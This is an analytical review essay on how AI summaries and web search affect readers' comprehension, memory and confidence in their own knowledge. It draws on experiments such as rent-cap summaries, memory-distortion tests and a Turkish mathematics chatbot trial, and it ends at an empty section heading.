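Suppose a tenant in a newer building reads a summary of an article about a rent cap. Down to 200 words, shortening the summary makes it more valuable, because each cut reduces reading time by a larger proportion than it reduces information. Somewhere between 200 and 100 words, the summary omits the exemption for newer buildings. The tenant then believes that the cap protects them when it doesn't, and the summary is worth less than the full article.

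How far a text can usefully be cut depends on the reader. For a tenant in a forty-year-old building, the exemption makes no difference, so the 100-word version keeps a usability of 1 and has a value of 0.80, the highest of any version. A model that doesn't know which tenant is asking can't tell how far to cut. Spitale and Germani conclude that such a system can only average over readers, and so will be wrong about most of them.

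They think links help because readers can safely use a shorter text if they can find the missing conditions in the source. If the 100-word summary linked to the clause on newer buildings, the tenant could find the exemption. But the tenant would have to open the link, which only about a quarter of people did in Melumad and Yun's experiment. The source also has to support the claim. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models working as research agents, which search for sources and cite them without supervision. More than 94% of their links worked and more than 80% led to something relevant, but the cited source supported the sentence only 39–77% of the time. When the agents made 150 searches instead of two, support fell by about 42%.

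Spitale and Germani therefore want AI tools to report three figures with each summary: the share of claims that have a link, the effort needed to find the passage behind a claim, and how often the passage supports the claim. A link to a forty-page report would score badly on effort even if the report were accurate.

The formula is a theoretical argument that Spitale and Germani did not fit to data, and it has two weaknesses as an account of learning. It measures value per minute, so it favours short texts even for people with plenty of time. Voters facing the 29 propositions on California's 1988 ballot would have needed nearly five hours to read a ten-minute article on each, and might sensibly have preferred 29 one-minute summaries. A tenant with one measure to decide and a free evening would do better with the full article, although its value in the table is only 0.10. The formula also treats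 the reader's effort only as a drawback, whereas Melumad and Yun argue that effort produces deep knowledge.

### AI summaries compared with human ones

The most favourable evidence for AI summaries comes from two experiments in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 193 Americans read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, written either by ChatGPT or by experts for a University of Washington blog, and then answered factual questions. The second, with about 1,900 participants, added a text on the Third World Liberation Front, a student movement of 1968, and compared ChatGPT's texts with Wikipedia articles that the researchers had edited to the same length.

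People who read ChatGPT's version scored 0.48 standard deviations higher in both experiments, so the average person in this group did better than roughly two-thirds of those who read the human version. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference. People who read ChatGPT versions with a liberal or conservative slant also scored higher than the Wikipedia group. The gains were similar across levels of income, education and digital skill, which gives some support to the view that summaries help people who know less.

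The first experiment favored ChatGPT because the researchers gave it the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them. The second was fairer, since every version of the text contained the answers. In both, people took the quiz straight after reading, so the results don't show how much they would have remembered a week later. The texts were also the same length, so the experiments tested the effect of wording rather than shortening. ChatGPT's sentences were shorter than Wikipedia's and scored as easier to read on standard formulas, which may be why people remembered more. Someone who read the whole Wikipedia article might have learned even more, but it would have taken longer.

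Results for medical summaries are similar, though AI has less of an advantage. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at a hospital in Split, Croatia, ran a randomised trial with 133 breast cancer patients. The patients read summaries about psychological support and exercise during treatment, written either by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, or by ChatGPT. The two groups did not differ significantly overall in how well they understood the summaries, how much they trusted them or whether they intended to follow the advice.

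In a further analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, comprehension was similar enough to count as equivalent between patients who read ChatGPT's summaries and those who read Cochrane's. The analysis could not establish equivalence for patients' confidence in their decisions, and those who read ChatGPT's summary on psychological support were more confident than those who read Cochrane's. Critics of AI summaries expect more confidence without better overall comprehension, but this appeared for only one of the two topics, so it is weak evidence for their view.

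In a study by Guo and colleagues, cited in Chan, Han and colleagues' *RELAY* (2026), people rated AI and human summaries of health research similarly but understood the human ones better. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies that recorded where people look, found mixed results. AI summaries supported learning in some settings, but the studies were small, with about 34 participants each on average.

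### AI summaries compared with the original

Etkin and colleagues compared AI summaries with the original text in an experiment and found that people with strong comprehension skills understood less from the summary. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, the researchers suggest that AI summaries often leave out details readers need to understand a text well.

Skilled readers may lose the most because they would have used the details that summaries leave out. Suppose an article makes ten points and its summary keeps six. A skilled reader might learn nine points from the article and six from the summary. A weaker reader might get lost in the article and learn four points, but learn five from the summary. These numbers are invented, but the weaker reader's gain is consistent with another study that Al-Refai and colleagues describe, in which students understood texts better and drew more inferences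 from them when ChatGPT had simplified them.

The measured loss from reading a summary instead of the full text depends on whether the quiz covers the whole article or only what the summary kept. A fair compromise would be to ask readers to decide something, such as whether a rent measure protects a particular tenant, and compare their decision with that of someone who had studied the full text.

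### Summaries written for one reader

The best length for a summary depends on the reader, so a model might write better summaries if it knew who was reading. Chan and colleagues tested this with 50 Americans who had no medical training. Each participant read three of Cochrane's plain-language summaries. For three other reviews, each participant asked a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the chatbot then wrote a summary based on those questions.

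Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 for the personalised summaries and 9.03 for Cochrane's. Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personalised version and 13 scored lower. Most of the drops were one point, but in some of the larger drops the conversation had moved into speculation or away from the review's main findings.

Factors other than personalisation could explain the gain. Participants always read the Cochrane summaries first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the personalised ones. They had also spent time asking about each review before they read its summary, and thinking up questions may have taught them something. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may not isolate the effect of personalisation.

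Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including clarity of explanation and apparent accuracy. But these ratings were almost unrelated to how well they understood what they had read, so a reader's sense that a summary is clear and suits them is a poor guide to whether they understood it.

In a separate test, the researchers had models tailor summaries to a user's profile. With basic facts about the user, GPT-5.2's summaries covered 56% of the questions that participants had asked, up from 43% without those facts. But the share of its added explanations that passages from the medical literature supported fell from 64% to 51%. An explanation can be true even if a handful of passages don't support it, though the drop suggests that tailoring a text raises the risk of errors. When the profile was written as a personal story, some smaller models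 also introduced or reinforced biased statements about groups of people in up to 6.5% of summaries, while GPT-5.2 never did.

### How often summaries are wrong

AI news summaries tend to be mostly right, but few are right in every detail. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested three web browsers with built-in AI. The summaries were fully accurate 42% of the time for Perplexity's Comet, 25% for Microsoft's Edge and 12% for Google's Chrome. Longer summaries were more accurate, so condensing may cause some of the errors.

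A few mistakes are enough to produce figures like these. If a summary makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Whether this matters depends on which claim is wrong. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union counted only significant errors and found at least one in 45% of AI assistants' news summaries, according to TV Technology's *Major Study Finds High Levels of Mistakes in AI-Generated News Summaries*. Gemini's figure was 76%, largely because it handled sources badly. None of these tests covered the AI Overviews on Google's search pages, so the figures can't be applied to them.

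Models have done worse with video, where they have to interpret what happens before they can condense it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise two short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries, each at least 300 words long, failed to mention the collision. Each contained seven to 21 mistakes. Two clips and one prompt can't establish a general error rate, and the Gemini model was a small one built for speed. But *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) also found serious problems when models summarised 120 clips. Only 64% of the summaries were complete, and 55% were free of factual errors.

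### What errors do to readers

Sim and colleagues then tested whether a wrong summary can change what people remember seeing. They borrowed the method from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in the 1970s that misleading information after an event can distort a witness's memory of it. In the experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then took a memory test. On the test, 83.6% of those who read the accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

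As SmarterArticles points out, the researchers introduced this error by editing AI summaries to give the wrong sign. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a summary contains a plausible mistake about a detail, but not how often AI summaries contain one. The accurate summary probably also reminded its readers of the right sign, so the 39-point gap combines its help with the harm from the edited summary.

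The question offered only two choices, so someone with no memory of the sign would be right half the time. If the two groups were about equal in size, 44.8% is close enough to 50% for chance to explain the difference. Many readers may have replaced the sign they saw with the one they read about, as SmarterArticles concludes, or the summary may have left them unsure and they guessed. Either way, they lost a detail they would probably have remembered with an accurate text. They still remembered other parts of the clip, since 96.6% of participants correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

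The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), reports that AI summaries had the same effect on memory whether or not readers knew that AI had written them, and however much they trusted AI. *First Impressions* (2026) found something similar when AI summaries appeared beside customer reviews. Participants said they relied more on the reviews, but the summaries had the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said they did. People who say they are skeptical of AI summaries may therefore still absorb their mistakes.

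These participants had seen the event themselves. Someone who reads a summary of an unfamiliar law has no memory of the law to distort, but also nothing to check the summary against, so they would probably accept a wrong exemption even more easily than the participants accepted a wrong road sign.

### When a summary is a fair replacement

A summary can reasonably replace the full text when the reader needs only the main point and that point holds without many conditions. Examples are a short history of a strike and a news story that someone wants to follow in outline. Laws, contracts, medical advice and research findings mostly don't qualify, because their exceptions are part of their meaning.

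The reader's background matters too. Spitale and Germani cite a study in which ten physicians compared clinical summaries by the best adapted models with summaries by medical experts. The physicians judged the AI summaries equivalent in 45% of cases, better in 36%, and worse in the remaining 19%. Physicians can fill in much of what a clinical summary leaves out, but patients usually can't, so they need a longer text or one that spells out the conditions.

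Skilled readers who have time for the original will probably learn more from it than from a summary, especially if they later have to explain or argue about the subject. For someone who would not have read the original, a summary with a few mistakes is usually better than nothing. Spitale and Germani call this the strongest objection to their own argument, and accept that it holds for some tasks. A researcher who only has to decide whether a paper is worth reading can rely on a very short summary, because they will notice any wrong impression once they open the paper.

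Spitale and Germani mainly worry that people will reuse summaries for purposes the summaries can't serve. A tenant in a forty-year-old building might learn everything they need from the 100-word version of the rent measure, then forward it to a friend in a new building, who would wrongly conclude that the cap protects them too. Checking whether the summary answered the first tenant's question would not catch this problem. They present this as a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked how people reuse an AI summary after it answers their original question.

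## Whether readers overrate what they know

A tenant who thinks they understand the rent measure after reading a summary has no reason to look for the exemptions it left out. Psychologists were studying people's tendency to overestimate their understanding long before AI summaries existed, first with household objects and then with search engines.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People have an *illusion of explanatory depth* when they believe they can explain how something works but find that they can't when they try. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote a step-by-step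 explanation of how four of these things work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at first.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice at once when they don't know a capital city, because no name comes to mind, but they can picture a zipper closing without knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people partly confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. A person who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know which button to press. A tenant who has read that a measure caps rent increases at 3% knows what it does for tenants, and may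 mistake this for knowing how it would affect the housing market.

Struggling to explain one thing seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general. In the first experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the devices they had not explained as well as for the one they had. In other experiments, people who tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual explanation for the falling ratings, that people discover gaps in their knowledge as they write, can't fully account for these results.

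Ratings can also fall just because people give them twice, so in two of their experiments Meyers and colleagues had a comparison group copy out a text instead of explaining anything. People who had explained something still reported knowing less. Melumad and Yun's participants rated their learning after writing advice, so they may have given lower ratings than they would have before writing it, whichever tool they had used.

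### Fisher, Goddu and Keil's search experiments

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) applied the idea to the internet in *Searching for Explanations*. They gave people questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes or how tornadoes form. Some participants searched online to confirm the details, while others used no outside sources. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated subjects, and those who had searched rated themselves higher.

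The unrelated subjects matter because reading about tornadoes doesn't help anyone explain how scientists date fossils. If people who have just read about tornadoes give a higher rating to their knowledge of tornadoes, that rating could be accurate. Fisher interprets the results as an illusion in which people count information they can find online as their own knowledge.

The nine experiments also tested several other explanations:

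- **Searchers may have read more.** They still rated themselves higher when people in the other group read the same material for the same length of time.
- **Searchers may have counted what they could look up.** The difference remained when the researchers made clear that people would have to explain the answers without outside help. Searchers also chose pictures of more active brains to represent their own.
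- **Searching may make people more confident about everything.** It had no such effect on questions about participants' own lives, which the internet can't answer.
- **Finding the answer may make people feel clever.** Searchers rated themselves higher even when the search engine returned nothing useful.

But as Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, the researchers did not score anyone's explanations. Because they had randomly assigned people to search or not, both groups should have known about the same amount about the unrelated subjects. Searchers therefore rated themselves too high relative to the other group. They may still have judged accurately what they could explain, since people who hadn't searched might have underrated themselves.

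Eliseev and Marsh (2023) reproduced the effect in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. In their four experiments, some people searched for explanations and others read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their own explanatory ability higher. Reading an AI summary is more like reading a supplied explanation than like searching, so this result alone suggests that AI summaries should make people less overconfident than web search does.

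### Comparing confidence with scores

Fisher, Adam Smiley and Tito Grillo tested both knowledge and confidence in *Information Without Knowledge*. Across five experiments, people studied for a quiz either by searching online for information or by receiving the same information directly. Searchers scored worse but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. Critics of AI summaries expect this pattern in people who read summaries, but here it appeared in people who searched.

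That seems to conflict with Melumad and Yun's finding that people who read a ChatGPT-style summary gave poorer advice than people who read linked websites containing the same facts. But the tasks were different. A quiz tests whether people took in the facts, and searching may distract them from that. Writing advice also requires connecting the facts, which searchers have to practise and summary readers don't. Someone who reads a summary could therefore do well on a quiz and badly on an explanation, and judge only one of these performances accurately.

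Mattes and Pieschl asked 166 people, mostly students and trainees in Germany, to write explanations with and without the internet. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after writing, and two raters scored the explanations from 0 to 7. With the internet, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points before writing and 0.55 after. Without it, they overestimated by 0.25 points both times. The differences between the two conditions were 0.19 standard deviations before writing and 0.16 after, about a third of the 0.55 standard deviations Pieschl found in an earlier study.

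This is fairly weak evidence. Mattes and Pieschl used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided test, the results would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Participants also had the internet open while they wrote, so their scores measure what they could produce with its help, not what they would know afterwards.

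Mattes and Pieschl then showed participants how the raters would score the answers. A top score required explaining how all the important parts of the process depend on each other and under what conditions. Participants overestimated themselves less once they knew this, particularly when judging answers they had written using the internet. So some of what researchers measure as overconfidence is disagreement about what counts as a good answer. A tenant who says they understand a rent measure may mean they know whether to vote for it, while a researcher may want them to explain why it exempts newer buildings.

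An experiment from 2008, *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, compared people's answers to the same questions before and after they searched the web. Of 905 answers, 636 were right before the search and 750 afterwards. People corrected 161 wrong answers but also replaced 47 right answers with wrong ones. Among those who gave a wrong answer, the share who felt confident or very confident in it rose from 55.3% before the search to 82.0% afterwards. For right answers, it rose from 61.6% to 95.5%.

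Searching therefore left people better informed overall but more confident in the mistakes they still made. An AI summary could easily do the same. If it corrects most of a reader's false beliefs about a rent law but gets one exemption wrong, the reader will know more than before but probably hold the wrong belief about the exemption more firmly.

### Fast answers

*We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) describes eight studies of why searching raises confidence, run by Adrian Ward, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Texas McCombs' *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* explains several of them. In one, people answered ten general knowledge questions, either alone or with Google. The Google users were understandably more confident in their ability to find information, but they were also more confident in their own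 memory. In another, people who had used Google on a first test predicted higher scores on a second test, to be taken without outside help, than people who had not.

Ward suspected that Google's speed was partly responsible. When people answer from memory, they usually have a moment of uncertainty in which they learn whether they know something. A search engine can supply the answer before that moment arrives. To test this, Ward had some people use a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. They were no more confident in their own knowledge than people who had worked without Google, and they did not expect to do better on the next test.

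Ward also tested whether people remember where their answers came from. Participants answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia, which gave the same answers. They then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from memory, answered it using the internet, or not seen it before. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to say they had answered from memory when they had found the answer online. Wikipedia shows an answer among other material on the page, which may help people remember that they had to look it up.

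In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi studied something closer to AI summaries: Featured Snippets, the short passages that Google takes from web pages and displays above its search results. People who saw a snippet immediately were more confident in their own knowledge than people who saw it after a delay or not at all. Their confidence also rose on topics unrelated to the snippet.

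An AI Overview appears in much the same place on the page as a snippet and is just as quick to use. It also saves people more work, since it may combine several sources while a snippet comes from one. If ease of retrieval is what raises confidence, AI Overviews should raise it at least as much as snippets do. This is an inference, because Hamilton and Qi did not test AI summaries. The effect could also be weaker, since a longer text takes more effort to read.

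Ease can't explain every result, though. Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, asked 178 people to answer 15 trivia questions. Some searched immediately, some had to think for six seconds before searching, and some had to answer all the questions themselves before they could search. People in the first two groups rated their thinking ability about equally and expected similar scores on a later quiz without a search engine. The third group gave lower ratings and expected lower scores.

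Writing down an answer made people more modest, but a six-second pause did not. One explanation is that writing leaves a record, so someone who has typed the wrong capital city can't later tell themselves they knew it all along. Ward's 25-second delay may have worked for the same reason, by giving people enough time to realise they had no answer.

### When searching had no effect

*The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment* (Lew and Flanagin, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against the search effect. In its first study, people tried to answer trivia questions until they had failed on five. The researchers then had 69 people search for the answers, gave the answers to 89, and gave the other 93 no answers. The three groups did not differ in how they rated their thinking, their memory or their ability to find information. A second study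 of 268 people again found no effect of searching on these ratings, or on the scores people expected on a later quiz.

In the second study, people who felt that the missing answers would come to them with a little thought expected to get 72% of the questions right on a similar quiz, compared with 52% for people who felt that the answers would not come. The first group also rated their memory higher. Lew and Flanagin could not assign this feeling at random, so some of these people may have been more confident because they actually knew more.

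One reason not to treat this as a refutation is that everyone in both studies had tried to answer the questions before anyone searched. In Flanagin and Lew's earlier experiment, people who tried to answer first lost the extra confidence that searching seems to bring. The groups were also fairly small. A comparison of 69 people with 93 would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and Mattes and Pieschl found differences less than half that size.

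Still, the results suggest that search raises confidence mainly when people already half know the answer. Ward had found the effect with questions of medium difficulty and explained it in the same way. People know the answers to easy questions and know that they can't answer very hard ones, but with questions in between, finding an answer can feel like remembering it. Fisher, Goddu and Keil may have encouraged this feeling by telling people to search to *confirm* the details.

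If familiarity with a topic leads readers to overrate what they know about it, a summary of an obscure city ordinance should do little to make them overconfident, because they know they had never heard of its rules. The risk would be higher for subjects people often hear about, such as immigration or inflation, where a fluent paragraph can seem to match what they already thought. Studies of AI summaries that use only unfamiliar topics could miss this effect.

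### What carries over to a summary

Most of these experiments trace people's overconfidence to searching, and an AI summary removes much of the searching. Someone who reads an AI Overview still types a query but doesn't choose among links or move between pages. Critics who cite these experiments against AI summaries therefore have to identify something in the experiments that a summary also has.

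Ease of retrieval is the best candidate for why readers overrate what they know. Ward removed the effect by slowing down the results, and Hamilton and Qi produced it by showing a ready-made answer at once. If ease is the cause, the effect should also differ between chatbots and search pages. An AI Overview usually appears within a second or two, while some chatbots now work for half a minute or more on a difficult question, which is longer than Ward's delay. Someone who waits that long has time to notice that they couldn't answer the question themselves.

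Getting an answer from a named assistant in conversation may also make it more obvious to people that the knowledge is not their own. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments on digital agents, programs that people question as they might a person. People who used an agent to find information did not rate their own cognitive abilities higher, unlike people who use a search engine. In the second experiment, an agent with human-like features may even have led people to rate their abilities lower than did people who used a less human-like agent or worked alone.

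These agents were much simpler than today's chatbots, and people might treat a chatbot differently after using it every day for a year. But the experiments give a reason to expect that summaries on search pages cause more overconfidence than chatbots do. These summaries have no name or voice, and people are used to thinking of what they find on a search page as something they looked up themselves.

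*Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation, takes a similar view. Based on nine experiments with explanations, translations and word searches, it concludes that the effect of searching on people's judgments of their own knowledge depends on the cues available while they search. By contrast, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, predicts that illusions of understanding will increase as answers become easier to get. The essay argues for this prediction but has no data on AI summaries. The experiments with digital agents suggest that answers can become easier to get without people mistaking them for their own knowledge.

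### Experiments with AI

The most direct test of AI and political news is *The News with ChatGPT*, by Kokil Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala. They randomly assigned 921 people in the US and India to one of four formats for finding news. People whose format used OpenAI's GPT-4o reported gaining more knowledge but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate information, especially when they talked with a chatbot. Participants who were not men gained more knowledge than men but lost more of their ability to spot misinformation.

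This looks like the substitution claim, in which people feel more informed while judging information less well, but GPT-4o may have caused it by choosing worse articles. In the other part of the study, Jaidka and Furniturewala compared 592,008 articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more controversial. People who read them might have become worse at spotting misinformation even without a summary, and a newer model that finds better articles might not have the same effect.

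The study's design also differs from ordinary use. Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, a later version of the study, explains that people talked to a chatbot running on Meta's Llama 3.1, while GPT-4o found the articles. The researchers told the chatbot to act as a tutor and help people reason towards answers to quiz questions they had already tried. The reported gains could therefore reflect real learning from this tutoring. The samples were also unusual, with about 95% of the Indian participants holding a master's degree or a doctorate.

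Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2024) measured overconfidence more directly in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*. They had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, then asked how many they had got right. Participants scored about three points higher than people who took the same test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

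The four points show overconfidence in answers that participants produced with ChatGPT, so participants may have overrated ChatGPT rather than themselves. Someone who reads an AI summary of a rent measure can make either mistake, by believing that the summary is more accurate than it is or by wrongly believing that they could explain the measure without it. A more accurate model would reduce the first error but do little about the second.

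The other evidence on AI answers doesn't settle how common overconfidence is. Taylor and Richey's ChatGPT users were about as confident as their Google users and learned about as much. In the Croatian trial with breast cancer patients, ChatGPT's summary raised confidence without improving overall comprehension, but only on one of two topics. Studies from 2026 that measured both perceived and tested knowledge are also mixed. Yu and colleagues found no difference between chatbot and search users on either measure. Chan and colleagues found that readers' ratings of a summary's quality were almost unrelated to how well they understood it, which indicates poor judgment but doesn't show whether readers overestimated their own knowledge.

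### Feeling less informed but still overconfident

In Melumad and Yun's study, AI users reported learning less than Google users did, while in Fernandes and colleagues' study, AI users overestimated their scores. Both results can be right, because people can feel less informed than searchers and still be overconfident, like the summary reader in the ten-question example.

Both groups can also be overconfident at once. Suppose that on another ten-question quiz, searchers expect 8 and score 6, while AI users expect 7 and score 4. The searchers are overconfident by 2 and the AI users by 3. The difference between the groups can also be worked out as

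extra overconfidence of AI users = (searchers' score − AI users' score) − (searchers' expected score − AI users' expected score)

which here is (6 − 4) − (8 − 7) = 1. AI users are more overconfident than searchers only if their scores fall by more than their expectations do. If they had expected 5 instead of 7, the result would be (6 − 4) − (8 − 5) = −1, and they would be better judges of their own knowledge than the searchers, despite knowing less.

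Melumad and Yun's results can't settle which group was more overconfident. Self-rated learning and the quality of written advice were both lower among AI users, but the two measures have no common unit, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared. Fernandes and colleagues used a common unit but had no group of web searchers. An experiment would need both to settle the question. It should also ask for predictions before people write or answer anything, since Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain something lowers people's ratings.

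The search experiments complicate this further, because web searchers are probably overconfident themselves. If Fisher and Ward are right, Melumad and Yun compared AI users with people who rated themselves too highly. AI users could then report learning less than searchers partly because they judge themselves more realistically. This would fit with *Mind or Machine?*, where people who got their information from an agent did not become more confident in themselves.

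People who overrate how much they know about a rent measure may stop reading about it too soon, because they have only their own sense of their knowledge to go on. To find out whether AI summaries have made this problem worse, researchers have to compare people who use them with people who search the web. The experiments give some reason to think that AI users overrate what they can do with AI, but little reason to think that they overrate their knowledge more than searchers do.

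### Not noticing a summary's influence

People can also misjudge how far a summary has shaped their opinions. *First Impressions* tested this with four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. The 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy each one. They first saw the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and finally the other. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers edited some summaries to make them positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

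Participants' opinions moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Whichever source people saw first had a lasting effect, though reviews could overturn an opinion formed from a summary and not the other way round. Summaries did not have more influence than reviews overall, and people followed the reviews more when the two disagreed. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, including in some cases where the summary had influenced them more.

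The result suggests that people can't reliably report how much a summary has influenced them, though finding a source helpful isn't quite the same as believing that it changed one's mind. A shopper could form an opinion from the summary because it came first, then find the reviews more helpful because they gave reasons. On a search page, the summary usually comes first, the position in which it had the most influence in the experiment, and most people never reach the sources that might overturn it.

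The effect of a summary could be harder to notice in politics, where people have no product to try out. *First Impressions* cites a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised discussions on social media as balanced. A reader of such a summary might answer every question about its contents correctly and still misjudge how divided people are.

### Making self-ratings more accurate

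Several of these experiments suggest ways to reduce overconfidence. A chatbot could ask users for their answer before giving its own, as Flanagin and Lew did with trivia questions. A search page could invite readers to explain the rent measure in a sentence. Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that even trying to explain something else would make readers more cautious.

But lower self-ratings are not always more accurate. In a further experiment, Flanagin and Lew found that the people who were worst at a task overestimated their performance relative to others, while the best underestimated theirs. With web access, the best performers no longer underestimated themselves. A prompt that makes everyone more modest could therefore make a beginner's self-rating more accurate and a housing lawyer's less accurate. Mattes and Pieschl's approach of telling people what a good answer has to include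 avoids this problem, because each person can compare their own knowledge with the standard. For a summary of the rent measure, the standard could be a short list of questions a voter should be able to answer, such as which buildings the measure covers and what happens when a tenant leaves.

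## What students retain when the assistant is taken away

A tenant might read a summary of the rent measure in September and vote on it in November. Few experiments on AI summaries can show what that tenant would remember, because researchers usually quizzed people within minutes of reading, and some let them keep the tool while they answered. Education researchers more often test people without the assistant, and a few test them weeks later, since schools want students to be able to do the work themselves. Some students also had grades at stake, which gave them more reason to try than Melumad and Yun's participants had.

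### Why effort helps people remember

Psychologists have found that people remember an answer better when they produce it than when they only read it, which is called the generation effect. People also remember a text better if they close it and try to recall it than if they reread it. This testing effect often appears only after some days. In the first few minutes, people who reread the text may do as well or better, so a quiz straight after reading can miss the benefit of recalling it.

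Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin (2025), in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, argue that putting thoughts into words helps students sort out what they think, so students who receive finished text lose a chance to learn. Their data support this only weakly. In their study, 118 computer science students in Sweden chose to write a report alone, have a language model revise their draft, or approve a text the model had written. The next day, the three groups scored about the same on a supervised exam on the same topics. Final course grades were highest for students who had the model revise their draft and lowest for those who approved its text, but both gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Because students chose their own group, the stronger ones may also have preferred one method.

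### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided that problem by assigning classes at random. They studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on a set of problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

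The classes differed only in how students practiced. Some students had their textbook and notes. Others had a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A third group had a guarded tutor that used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table shows the average share of points in each part, calculated by adding each chatbot's estimated effect to the textbook group's average.

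| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged. These estimates adjust for students' earlier grades and other differences. The simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had planned in advance showed a smaller but still statistically significant exam loss of about 11% for the plain chatbot.

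The students' messages suggest that the loss came from copying. In each session, between 49% and 68% of their first messages to the plain chatbot either pasted in the problem or asked for the answer. Students with the guarded tutor learned to use it differently, and by the fourth session their most common first message was an attempt at a solution. The plain chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the loss. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, but they found no sign that students did worst on the exam problems whose practice versions it most often got wrong.

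Models from late 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so a current chatbot would probably raise practice scores further. But students who copy its answers would not get more practice just because more of the answers are correct.

Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap was back to its usual size on the exam. A study that measured only practice would have appeared to confirm the hope that AI will help those who know least. The exam came only minutes after the practice, so the experiment measured what students had failed to learn and can't show how much they would have forgotten by the end of term.

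### What the students believed

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used the plain chatbot scored lower than the textbook group, but their ratings were not detectably lower. Critics of AI summaries expect this pattern.

Students' ratings of their own performance were too imprecise to show whether they noticed how much worse they did on the exam after using the plain chatbot. Students with weaker grades from the year before scored lower on the exam and also rated their performance lower. Based on that relationship, an exam loss as large as the plain chatbot's should come with a fall in ratings of about 0.10 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The estimated fall was 0.02, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.13. The students may therefore have noticed nothing, or they may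 have noticed about as much as that relationship predicts.

The clearest evidence of overconfidence in the experiment comes from the guarded tutor. Its users' exam scores were not measurably different from the textbook group's, but they believed they had done significantly better. They also said they would give up nearly four more minutes of exam time to have the tutor's help than the textbook group would give up for ChatGPT.

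### Essays and brain recordings

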